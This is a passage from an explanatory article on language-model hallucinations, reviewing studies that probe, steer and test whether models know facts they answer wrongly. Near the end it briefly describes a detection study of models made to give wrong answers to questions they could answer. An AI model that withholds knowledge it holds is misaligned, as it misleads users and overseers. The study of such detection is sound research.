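Ruscio and Thompson also paired each failure that the logit lens could read with an unreadable one that had nearly the same margin. The readable failures recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. In Llama 3.1 8B, 75 percent of the readable failures recovered, compared with 92 percent of the unreadable ones. The difference was statistically clear in five of the eight models, although these pairs have the same record-matching problem as the removal test. The five Qwen3 models don't have that problem, and their readable failures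 also recovered less often, by 8 to 31 points. That difference was statistically clear in three of the five.

The invented case suggests how this can happen. Suppose a second failure has the hidden state (7, 6), so that both tokens start higher but the margin is the same:

| | Oasis | Blur | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure, before the edit | 3.0 | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| First failure, after | 10.0 | 9.2 | +0.8 |
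| Second failure, before the edit | 7.0 | 9.0 | −2.0 |
| Second failure, after | 10.0 | 10.8 | −0.8 |

The edit raises Oasis to the same level in both failures, so it adds 7 in the first and only 3 in the second, where Blur stays ahead. The readable failures in the study resemble the second one, because their correct tokens started closer to the target and needed smaller edits. In Qwen3-4B, the original rival stayed ahead after the edit in 50 percent of the readable failures and 20 percent of the matched unreadable ones. Ruscio and Thompson don't conclude that stronger rivals cause the difference, because readout vectors vary in length and the pairs are only roughly matched.

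Part of the result may therefore come from using a fixed target, and it doesn't show that the traces are useless. But it is strong evidence against the idea that a readable answer needs only a small boost to become the answer given. A token can have clear support in the middle layers and still need more than the usual amount to overtake a competing token.

### From the first token to the full answer

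When Ruscio and Thompson applied the edit while the models were generating text, the correct first token appeared in 83 to 93 percent of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 30 to 38 percent.

The edit comes after the last layer, so it can influence the rest of the answer only through the token it selects. In effect, the edit supplies the first token, and the model generates the rest. A first token often fits several names, as "San" fits both San Diego and San Francisco. But if the whole answer is one token, the edit has supplied all of it.

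This makes the experiment very close to the one by Sok and colleagues, who supplied the first token directly and corrected a similar share of errors. Their hint worked on about two thirds of the errors where the correct token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and on less than a third of those where it had ranked below the top thousand. So the rank of the correct token helps predict whether the model can complete the answer.

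They also tried to find the right start without knowing the answer. They had Llama 3.1 8B continue from each of 36 possible first characters, then chose one result using the model's scores. For two thirds of the questions, at least one candidate was correct. But the method gained only about as much as beam search, a standard technique that follows several likely continuations at once. The model continued the correct start more confidently than most others, but usually less confidently than its own wrong start.

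### Moving an answer between two prompts

In a second experiment, Ruscio and Thompson took the support from a run in which the model succeeded. They searched for questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another, for instance with "Q:" and "A:" in place of "Question:" and "Answer:". Since the model produced the answer in one format, the fact is stored, and the error in the other format is a failure to express it. They found only 18 to 45 such cases per model among the 500 questions searched.

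For each pair, they copied part of the computation at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing run, then let the remaining layers continue. As a control, they copied the same part from a successful run on a different question. The table gives the share of failing prompts on which the correct first token now won:

| What they copied | From the same question | From a different question |
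|---|---|---|
| Hidden state entering the last quarter of the layers | 56–89% | 0–12% |
| MLP outputs in the last quarter | 50–90% | 0–10% |
| Attention outputs in the last quarter | 24–64% | 0–36% |

The high numbers in the first row are not surprising in themselves, because a state from a run that is about to answer correctly should help. The control shows that the benefit is specific to the fact, so a state from just any successful run is not enough.

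The other rows show that by the last quarter of the layers, the hidden state already carries much of what the failing run lacks. The outputs of the late MLPs support the fact in every model, while late attention had a statistically clear effect in only two. Copying the outputs of an equally large group of middle layers also worked, in 39 to 74 percent of cases. The experiment can't show where the model stores the fact or where it first retrieves it, because a copied output may pass on something that an earlier layer produced.

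For a developer, the catch is the same as before. Someone has to know which of the two formats gave the right answer.

### When the answer is in the prompt

The clearest case of a model holding an answer and failing to give it comes from a task where the answer is in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, released in February 2026, uses prompts that assign one word to a first key and another to a second ("KEY1 = [apple]", "KEY2 = [banana]"), with filler after each, and then ask for the first. The filler repeats the wrong word a dozen times. With 256 filler tokens after each assignment, Qwen2.5-3B was right on 20 percent of trials. In this setting, as mentioned earlier, a final-layer probe found the right word in 74 percent of the cases where the model named a wrong one, compared with 2 percent for guessing.

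The probe's accuracy depends on the layer and the difficulty of the task. Halfway through the model, the probe was right only 8 percent of the time, so the answer became readable in the later layers. With 512 filler tokens, the model never answered correctly, but the final-layer probe was right 39 percent of the time. On a second task, which asks for the first of several values given to the same key, that probe was right 35 percent of the time with 256 filler tokens and 12 percent with 512.

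On the first task, restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens corrected nearly all the wrong answers. With 1,024 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. The study describes controls that restate an irrelevant or wrong assignment but reports no results for them, so the repeated format may have contributed to the improvement. The repair failed for Llama 3.2 3B on the second task with 2,048 tokens, where the model had stopped naming any of the candidates.

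This kind of error needs a different repair from a failure to recall a stored fact. The correct word is in the prompt, so it doesn't matter whether the model ever learned it, and software can repeat the relevant passage near the question. The Boardwalk question contains no such passage, and adding a sentence about where Oasis first played would just give the model the answer.

The two studies also differ in which components favoured the correct answer. When the researchers copied parts of a successful run into a failing one, late attention layers tended to restore the correct word, while the last MLPs tended to push towards the wrong one. In the PopQA experiment, late MLP outputs supported the correct answer. This may be because attention fetches words from the prompt, whereas a recalled fact has to come from the parameters. The contrast is only suggestive, though, because the studies used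 different models and measures.

### Steering towards truth without knowing the answer

A practical repair has to work without being given the correct answer. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced one attempt, called inference-time intervention. They used probes to find directions in a model's internal activations associated with true answers, then pushed the activations along those same directions for every question while the model wrote. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, this raised the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

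DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues introduced the same year, changes only how the model chooses the next token. It compares the final layer's logits with those from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability grows by the largest factor between the two. If "Blur" goes from 40 percent at the earlier layer to 45 percent at the last, while "Oasis" goes from 5 to 30 percent, DoLa picks Oasis, because its probability grew sixfold and Blur's grew by only an eighth. DoLa raised the original LLaMA models' scores on TruthfulQA by 12 to 17 points.

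*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) retested both methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which answers about 61 percent of TruthfulQA questions truthfully and informatively without either one. The best of seven DoLa settings scored 1 point below plain greedy decoding, and the best setting of inference-time intervention scored 2 points below. The tests used Sun's own reimplementations and only 100 to 200 questions. That is too few to distinguish a small loss from a small gain, but enough to detect gains as large as the original ones.

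Asking the model to reason before answering raised its score by 12 points on 200 questions. But such scores depend heavily on which model marks the answers. The same greedy answers scored 61 percent with one marking model and 39 percent with another. Having the model criticise and revise its answer raised the score by 3.1 points with the first marking model and lowered it by 3.9 with the second.

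*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests why pushing along truth directions repairs few errors. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, pushing along a general direction common to all the domains tested made the model less truthful. Most directions specific to one domain helped, but mostly by making the model more confident in correct answers it already favoured. They had very little effect when it favoured the wrong answer.

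### Realigning knowledge and prediction

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, developed a method that adapts to each question. They train two linear probes on the same hidden state. One predicts the correct option, and the other predicts the option the model will choose. Their method, KAPPA, then finds the smallest change to the hidden state that makes the second probe's scores match those the first probe gave originally. Leaving out constants,

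$$\min_{h'} \|h' - h\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W_{\text{pred}}^{\top} h' = W_{\text{know}}^{\top} h$$

If the first probe favours option A and the second favours B, the new state should lead the model towards A. The probes need labelled questions for training, but nobody has to know the answer to the question at hand.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B when the researchers applied the change at six layers:

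| Multiple-choice test | Model alone | With KAPPA | First probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| GSM8K word problems | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

DoLa, tested for comparison on six benchmarks and two models, changed accuracy by between −3.0 and +0.6 points. KAPPA's gain on TruthfulQA was smaller for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 58.8 to 64.1 percent, even though the first probe reached 80.1 percent.

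This is good evidence that a developer can sometimes turn a readable answer into the answer the model gives. But most of the readable answers were not facts the model had failed to recall. On five tests of knowledge, there was almost nothing to recover, because the first probe was at most 3.4 points more accurate than the model, and on four of them it was within 0.6 points of it.

The large gains came on tests with other regularities that a probe can learn. The correct answer to about half of the questions in BBQ is "undetermined", but Llama chose that option in only 13 to 27 percent of cases. A probe could do better just by favouring it, which would be closer to fitting a threshold than to finding a hidden fact. Armstrong and colleagues had found that the false answers in TruthfulQA are often recognisable without the question.

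When Park and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B answer freely instead of choosing from options, KAPPA raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7 to 44.2 percent. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 91.6 to 90.7 percent.

### Accurate probes and modest repairs

A probe that detects errors very well may still be of little use for improving a model's answers. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe that predicted whether Qwen2.5-3B's written solutions to math problems were correct, with an AUC of 0.95. Pushing the hidden states away from the probe's error direction gained at most 3 points, and the strongest push lost 6. Using the probe to choose among sampled solutions did no better than a majority vote.

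Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. Another, simpler reason may be that moving away from "wrong" doesn't necessarily lead towards any particular answer. In their most dramatic test, mixing hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt in equal parts cut accuracy from 65 percent to 0. But the states came from a different text, and the mixture made the output incoherent, so the test can't show whether the error signal is causal.

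Steering can leave most errors uncorrected even when there are only two possible verdicts, so that moving away from the wrong one leads to the right one. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this on 400 medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 of the hazards, while a probe on its hidden states separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. The researchers then steered the model along the difference between its average state on hazards it had recognised and on hazards it had missed. Weak steering corrected 5 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 5 it had recognised. Steering ten times as strong corrected 19 and made the model miss 4, which left three quarters of the original misses uncorrected.

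The probe's score probably overstates how much information about hazards the model had encoded. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier using only each case's source would reach an AUC of 0.83.

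## How many wrong answers concern things the model knows

Recent studies imply that models know the right answer to between 4 and 80 percent of the questions they get wrong. Much of that variation comes from how researchers test whether a model knows something.

### One set of errors, five tests

Take an invented set of 100 wrong answers from one model, all to questions like "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" Here is how many of the right answers the model might turn out to know under five different tests:

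| Test | Answers the model "knows" |
|---|---|
| Same question again, right in at least five of eight attempts | 4 |
| Same question again, right at least once in eight attempts | 18 |
| Ten other wordings, right at least once | 45 |
| Four options, picks the right one | 61 |
| Two yes/no questions about the component facts, both right | 70 |

Every row covers the same model and the same errors. Repeating the question is a hard test because the model has already failed on that wording. Rewording it may give a better cue, but ten wordings also give the model ten chances to guess the answer.

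The scores in the last two rows include more lucky guesses. If the model recognises 48 of the answers and picks at random for the other 52, it gets 13 of those right, for a total of 61. The yes/no questions might ask whether Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, and whether Blur did. Because each question names both the band and the club, the model only has to confirm or reject the link. If it can do that for 60 of the answers and guesses on the other 40, it gets both questions right for 10 of those, for a total of 70.

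### Errors on questions the model had answered correctly

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), Simhi, Herzig and colleagues separated errors made without the relevant knowledge from errors made despite it. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

The researchers gave each model three example questions with correct answers, then had it answer each test question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with some randomness. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were correct and as unknown if none were, and they excluded questions with one to five correct answers.

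Under this rule, a model can't get a known question wrong with the original prompt, because its greedy answer has to be right. So the researchers changed the prompt to induce errors, in four ways:

- Truthful: an instruction to give factual and precise answers.
- Persona: a request for help written in the voice of an invented character.
- Alice-Bob: a story with spelling mistakes about two students taking a hard test. Bob, the weaker student, answers the questions and needs only two out of four to pass.
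- Snowballing: three other questions with false answers, such as "helium" for the element with the symbol H.

The models then got 4 to 24 percent of the known questions wrong. The false examples caused the most errors, but even the instruction to be factual led to errors on 4 to 12 percent. For example, Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but with this instruction it answered "Arctic fox". The instruction may not be the only cause, since that prompt also contained one worked example instead of three.

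Adding an instruction to be factual corrected 9 to 51 percent of the errors on known questions, but only 1 to 3 percent of those on unknown ones. This suggests a real difference between the two groups of questions. But the models had already answered the known questions correctly under a slightly different prompt, so almost any change to the prompt had a fair chance of bringing back the right answer.

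### Certain and wrong

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tested whether a model makes such errors only when it is unsure. They used the Alice-Bob prompt and a new one in which a child asks for help with a big school project. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. The last of these groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

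To separate certain from uncertain answers, they chose the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes if wrong answers should fall below it and right answers above it. With $C$ for certainty, $H_i$ for the wrong answers and $F_j$ for the right ones,

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \Big( \sum_i \mathbb{I}[C(H_i) > t] + \sum_j \mathbb{I}[C(F_j) < t] \Big)$$

Suppose five wrong answers have certainties of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and five right ones have 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The best threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.6. One wrong answer is above it, so 20 percent of the errors count as certain.

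In the experiments, 10 to 40 percent of the errors on known questions counted as certain. "Certain" is relative here, since the threshold for Mistral's base version was a probability of about 0.5. In the instruct version, however, about a fifth of the errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

These high-certainty errors also recurred across prompts more often than by chance. For Llama on TriviaQA, they overlapped by 27 percent between the two prompts, compared with 4 percent for random sets of errors of the same size. Models therefore seem consistently prone to getting some known facts wrong.

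The researchers removed 10 to 45 percent of the candidate errors before counting, because exact matching had marked some acceptable answers, such as synonyms, as wrong. They deliberately made this filter strict, so it probably also removed some real errors.

### Knowledge crossed with certainty

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, combined the two distinctions:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
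|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model does not know the answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

They dropped the false examples and added 56 more realistic prompts, including requests modelled on real conversations and a standard instruction to rely on verifiable facts. In a small study, people rated these prompts as neutral. Across all the prompts in the main comparison, the same three models got 4 to 14 percent of the questions wrong when they knew the answers. With the realistic prompts, the models were certain of their wrong answer in 9 to 43 percent of such errors, depending on the model and the measure.

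The 4 to 14 percent is a share of known questions, not a share of errors, but the paper's counts allow a conversion. Llama knew the answers to 15,829 TriviaQA questions and got 5.21 percent of them wrong with the realistic prompts, which is about 825 errors. It did not know another 7,356. If it also got all of those wrong, the share of errors that concern known facts is

$$\frac{825}{825 + 7356} \approx 10\%$$

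The same calculation for every model, dataset and type of prompt shows that 4 to 12 percent of wrong answers concern things the model knows. The share would stay below 20 percent even if the models also got every in-between question wrong and all of those counted as known. Errors about known facts that a model makes with certainty are rarer still. For Mistral, they make up less than 2 percent of all errors when certainty is measured by probability.

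To check the split between known and unknown questions, the researchers steered the models' internal activations from the average for wrong answers towards the average for right ones. This corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on known questions and 5 to 7 percent of those on unknown ones, which suggests that the models had stored some of the "unknown" facts.

### Are induced errors like natural ones?

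Simhi and colleagues regard the use of induced errors as a main limitation of *HACK*, since natural errors may have different triggers and properties. Their results support this concern. Of the questions a model got wrong under at least one of two types of prompt, it got only 29 to 47 percent wrong under both. Which known facts a model fails on therefore depends heavily on the prompt, and a different mix of prompts could change the share of wrong answers that concern known facts.

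The method also misses some of these errors. It starts from a wording that works and looks for one that fails, so it counts a fact as unknown if the model would give it only under a different wording. A user who happens to choose a poor wording gets this kind of error.

### Errors that vanish when the question is reworded

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, started from wrong answers and looked for a wording of the question that would correct them. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, using up to 30 paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings for each question.

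Kim and colleagues called the original error a semantic illusion if any attempt gave the right answer. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. If every attempt was wrong and the model never expressed doubt, the researchers called the error a confabulation. A third group contains questions that the model never answered correctly but expressed doubt about at least once. Kim and colleagues did not count these as hallucinations.

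| Instructions | Error vanishes | Error persists | Model expresses uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| The same, plus one that allows "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The second row shows that the model expressed uncertainty at least once on nearly all of the questions with persistent errors when an instruction allowed it to. Most of those errors were therefore not firm false beliefs.

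The 62 percent is a generous count of what the models know, because one right answer is enough. The median question in this group got a right answer on only 13 percent of the variants for Llama and 17 percent for Gemma. Thirty paraphrases, three instructions and five settings make 450 attempts. If a model had a 1 percent chance of guessing correctly each time, and the attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once with a probability of

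$$1 - 0.99^{450} \approx 0.99$$

Real attempts by one model are far from independent, so luck matters less than this suggests. Luck is also unlikely to explain the correct answers when the model gets a question right on a fifth or more of the variants, but it is hard to rule out when the model gets a question right only once or twice.

More paraphrases could also correct some of the persistent errors. As the researchers added paraphrases, 18 to 24 percent of the errors they had classed as persistent moved into the first group, so they treat the 36 percent as an upper bound on the knowledge that rewording can't reach. About ten paraphrases were enough to give labels that largely agreed with those from all 30.

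The labels also predicted which errors other methods could correct, although those methods received only the original question. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30 percent of the vanishing errors they detected and 4 percent of the persistent ones. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20 percent of the persistent ones.

Researchers often don't check whether rewording a question would help a model answer correctly. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers on hallucination. Of the papers that passed their first filters on definition and uncertainty, about 14 concluded that a model needed new knowledge, and most of those had not done this check.

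### Knowing both facts and choosing wrongly

A model can also know all the facts a question depends on and still combine them wrongly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. One describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Both fit the first three details, but Einstein won the Nobel Prize, so the answer is Witten.

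In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had. They tested four models, each in two settings with less or more thinking. These are the results for five of the eight settings:

| Model and thinking | Errors | Both facts right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 699 | 60.7% | 38.1% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 182 | 36.3% | 58.8% | 4.9% |
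| GPT-5.2, low | 344 | 57.6% | 39.0% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 309 | 45.3% | 49.2% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 73 | 78.1% | 21.9% | 0% |

In each of the eight settings, 36 to 80 percent of the errors occurred even though the model had answered both direct questions correctly. At most 5.5 percent occurred when it had answered neither correctly. Hu and colleagues conclude that complete ignorance explains few of the errors.

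The 5.5 percent figure probably understates ignorance, though. The correct answer is always "yes" to one of the two direct questions and "no" to the other. A model that knew nothing and said "no" to both would get exactly one right, so its error would be counted in the middle column. For Claude with low thinking, that column holds 266 of the 699 errors. Some of them reflect partial knowledge, but the test can't show how many.

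Luck is a smaller problem for the 424 errors where Claude had both facts right. If it had answered each question by tossing a coin, it would have got both wrong about as often as both right, but it got both wrong only nine times. It could still have made educated guesses, for example by assuming that a very famous physicist has a Nobel Prize.

The share of Gemini's errors that concern things it knows is high partly because it knows so much. It answered both direct questions correctly for 97 percent of all the pairs, which left few pairs where ignorance could cause an error. Even a very reliable model can therefore have a high share. Gemini also helped to write the questions, which makes comparisons with the other models uncertain.

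### Why a comparison is harder than a recall question

To recall where Oasis first played, a model has to produce one fact about one named band. To answer the Witten question, it has to notice which detail separates the candidates, recall that detail for both, and take account of the word "never". The direct questions name both the person and the prize, so the model can skip the first step. A model can fail at any of the three steps even if it can confirm both facts when asked.

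When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, Claude's errors with low thinking fell from 699 to 5, and there were no errors in six of the eight settings. So the models can make the comparison when given the facts. More thinking also helped Claude. Errors where it had both facts right fell from 424 to 66, while the other errors fell from 275 to 116, as one would expect if thinking helps the model combine the facts before it chooses.

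Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations common in the training text, which they think outweigh the detail that decides the question. They could not inspect the training data, so this remains a hypothesis. A simple preference for famous names does not explain the errors, since errors were less frequent in all eight settings when the wrong candidate was the more famous one.

The same paper includes 500 everyday choices in which the prompt contains the information needed to decide. One of its motivating examples asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. The four models got between 3.6 and 36.4 percent of the 500 choices wrong. Hardly any of those errors can be due to a missing fact, so counting them with errors on factual questions would further raise the share of errors "despite knowledge".

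### Why the figures differ

| Study | Task | Models | Test of knowledge | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues, 2024 | Factual questions with changed prompts | Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Right in six of six attempts with the original prompt | 4–24% of known questions answered wrongly |
| *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* | The same, with child and Alice-Bob prompts | The same three, their instruct versions and Gemma 2 27B | The same | 10–40% of errors on known questions made with certainty |
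| *HACK* | The same, with realistic prompts added | The same three for the main count | The same | 4–14% of known questions, or about 4–12% of errors |
| Kim and colleagues | Factual questions | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B | Right at least once under any rewording, instruction or decoding setting | 62% of errors |
| Hu and colleagues | Choosing between two similar scientists | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Both yes/no questions right | 36–80% of errors |

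The first two rows are not shares of all errors, so they can't be compared directly with the last two. The most useful comparison is between *HACK* and Kim and colleagues, since both used Llama 3.1 8B and TriviaQA, yet their shares differ by a factor of at least five. Kim and colleagues also used SimpleQA, whose harder questions should have lowered their share. The most likely reason for most of the gap is therefore how each study tested whether the model knew the answer. One required six right answers out of six with a single wording, while the other accepted one right answer from any of hundreds of attempts.

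The share also depends on the model and the questions. On WikiProfile, most of Gemini 3 Pro's errors concerned facts it had stored, but few of Gemma3 1B's did. In Sadi and colleagues' study, models failed again on nearly all the difficult questions they had got wrong.

The relevant test for a developer depends on what the product can do. If the software can send several rewordings of a question and recognise the right answer among the results, the 62 percent is more relevant. If the model gets only one attempt at whatever the user types, a fact that comes out once in 450 attempts is of little use. None of the five studies drew its errors from real users' conversations, though Simhi and colleagues suggest doing so as a next step in *HACK*.

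## When changing the output is enough and when knowledge must be added

To fix a wrong answer, a developer first has to find out what kind of error it is. No single test settles this, because a model can pass or fail each one for the wrong reason, but several tests together narrow it down. All of them require knowing the right answer, so developers can use them to study a sample of past errors and choose a remedy, but not to check new answers as users receive them.

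The example is again the question "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?", to which a model answered "Blur". All the test results for this example are invented. The tests are ordered from least to most effort.

### Ask again, reword the question, allow thinking

Suppose the developer repeats the question ten more times and the model answers "Blur" each time. In 40 attempts across ten other wordings, it answers "Oasis" twice, "Happy Mondays" three times, "The Stone Roses" twice and "Blur" the other 33 times.

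If "Oasis" had come up often and in several wordings, the model would almost certainly have stored the fact. Two times in 40 is much weaker evidence, because the other Manchester bands came up about as often, which is what we would expect if the model were guessing among bands from that city. Comparing the right answer with equally plausible wrong ones is a simple way to avoid mistaking a lucky guess for stored knowledge.

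A model may have stored a fact even if it gets the question wrong every time. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 answers to each question from language models, then trained the models on other facts. Afterwards, the models correctly answered 6 to 13 percent of the questions on which all 128 samples had been wrong. Because the training had not covered these facts, the models had probably already stored some of them, though other correct answers may be better guesses.

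Next, the developer turns thinking on, and the model answers "Oasis" in three of eight attempts. That is useful whatever the reason, but it doesn't show that the model recalled the fact. If the model reasons that "the Boardwalk was in Manchester, so probably Oasis", it is making an educated guess, and the same method will fail when the obvious band is the wrong one. A question whose answer is harder to guess gives better evidence of recall. When asked where Oasis first played, the model names the Boardwalk, a small club few people would guess, in seven of eight attempts. If thinking hadn't helped at all, the developer could have concluded little, because thinking fails to recover many stored facts.

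### Offer options, then supply the original context

The model picks Oasis every time when the other options are Blur, Suede and Pulp. But Oasis is the only Manchester band of the four, so knowing where the club was is enough to choose it. When the alternatives are also Manchester bands (Happy Mondays, The Stone Roses and The Smiths), the model picks Oasis in six of eight attempts.

Repeating a multiple-choice question does little to rule out lucky guesses, because a model often makes the same guess each time. Changing the alternatives and their order is a better check. A model that passes can tell the right answer from the wrong ones it was shown, but it might not be able to produce the answer without options. Failure makes it more likely that the model lacks the knowledge, though it might still produce the fact in a more familiar context.

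The test of context comes closest to showing whether a fact is stored. The developer turns thinking off and has the model continue an article about Oasis that stops just before the name of the club. The model writes "the Boardwalk" in six of eight attempts. To check whether the rest of the article gives the answer away, the developer replaces the band's name with an invented one and changes nothing else. The model then writes "the Boardwalk" only once. Since the rest of the article rarely produces the answer on its own, the model has very probably stored the fact.

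If the model had failed with the original article, the best explanation would be that it didn't know the fact, although it might have learned it from a different text. This test takes more preparation than the earlier ones but is still affordable. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of running all their tests on 2,150 facts at about $500 for one leading model.

### Compare output probabilities, then train a probe

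The last two tests need access to the model's logits or hidden states. They help show where in the process the model loses the answer.

For the original question, the model gives "Blur" a probability of 61 percent and "Oasis" 3 percent. If Oasis had been a close second, a small change in how the model selects its answer might have been enough. Even then, a famous name can score well whatever the question is, so the developer also asks for any well-known British band. Oasis gets 5 percent, so the Boardwalk question did not raise its probability. This suggests that the model failed to recall Oasis, rather than recalling it and narrowly favoring another answer at the readout. On yes/no questions, the same comparison can reveal a misplaced threshold.

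Finally, the developer trains a probe on other questions and uses it to score candidate answers to this one, and it ranks Oasis first. This result is informative only if the probe beats the model's own output scores, a classifier that sees only the text, and a probe trained on shuffled labels. If it does, the result shows that the model's hidden states favor Oasis once the name is in the input. A developer could then use such a probe to choose among several sampled answers, if Oasis is one of them. A low score for Oasis would not prove that the model lacks the fact.

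*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) used a related method to distinguish withheld knowledge from removed knowledge. The test shows a model several candidate answers and reads from its hidden states which one it recognizes as correct. In some cases, an instruction or special training caused models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer. Their recognition of the correct answers stayed far above its level on questions they had never been able to answer. When further training had removed the knowledge, recognition fell to about that level.

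The test needs candidate answers and can't distinguish removed knowledge from knowledge the model never had. Dingeto also accepts that a little more training can restore some of what seemed to be gone, so a low reading doesn't prove that the parameters hold nothing. The model could give the tested answers under normal conditions, so the results don't show how the test would perform on an ordinary failure of recall.

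### Sorting 100 errors

To use invented numbers again, a developer might sort 100 errors from one product into 14 on yes/no questions and 86 on open questions about facts.

| Result of the tests | Errors | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refitted cut-off corrects the yes/no answer | 14 | Misplaced threshold | Recalibration |
| Right with thinking | 26 | Mostly recall failure | Thinking |
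| Wrong with thinking, right in the original context | 24 | Mostly recall failure | Training that improves recall |
| Wrong in every test | 36 | Mostly missing knowledge | Search, further training or abstention |

Some of the 24 will be lucky guesses. To estimate how many, the developer runs the same test on events that happened after the model's training data ends. Suppose the model completes 10 percent of those articles correctly. If a share $s$ of the facts is stored and the model guesses the rest correctly at a rate $g$, the share that passes is $p = s + (1-s)g$, so

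$$s = \frac{p-g}{1-g} = \frac{0.40-0.10}{1-0.10} \approx 0.33$$

Thinking didn't fix 60 of the errors, and 24 of those passed, so $p$ is 0.40 here. This means about 20 of the 60 facts are stored and about 40 are probably missing.

Some of the 26 answers would have come right on a second attempt without thinking, so before choosing remedies, the developer needs to measure how many and credit thinking only with the rest. The developer also needs to test each remedy on questions the model got right, since a new threshold or a long chain of thinking can spoil correct answers.

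The categories matter less if the product can search, because search supplies the fact whether or not the model has stored it. It could therefore fix many of the recall failures too. Improving recall is most worthwhile where search is slow, expensive or unavailable.

### Training a model to recall more

Reinforcement learning can improve recall even when the model answers without thinking. Yang and colleagues trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and another model marks them. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. The researchers removed test questions about any fact in the training set, so the models couldn't have learned the test answers there. Averaged over the three models, the share of correct answers was:

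| Questions | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.9% | 57.3% | 65.2% |
| Natural Questions | 24.8% | 26.2% | 39.1% |
| PopQA | 20.5% | 25.8% | 27.1% |
| SimpleQA | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% |

The average relative gain from training is about 27 percent, but there was no gain on SimpleQA, because the method needs some right answers to reward and the models produced very few on those questions. Without this training, taking the most common of 32 answers from the model brought only small gains, and asking it to reason first helped less than the training did.

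The more often a model had produced the right answer before training, the more likely training was to fix the error. The trained model answered correctly about 52 percent of the time when 9 to 16 of the 128 samples had been right, and about 84 percent of the time when at least 65 had been right. On Natural Questions, one or two attempts by a trained model were often as good as 16 or 32 by the original, but with 256 attempts the original nearly caught up. Yang and colleagues infer that training raises the ranking of answers the model already holds and doesn't add new ones. The results fit this explanation, although more attempts also mean more lucky guesses.

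Training can also improve how well a model recalls facts by thinking. In Ma and Hewitt's *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, reinforcement learning on trivia raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 60.1 to 70.0 percent on TriviaQA, but only from 3.5 to 4.1 percent on SimpleQA. The right answer appeared earlier in the thinking in many of the newly correct cases, but the thinking itself did not clearly improve.

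Better prompts may achieve part of the same effect without training. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, found that reasoning models recall more facts than versions trained only to follow instructions. Prompting those versions to work step by step from broader categories to narrower ones closed most of the gap.

### Adding facts by fine-tuning

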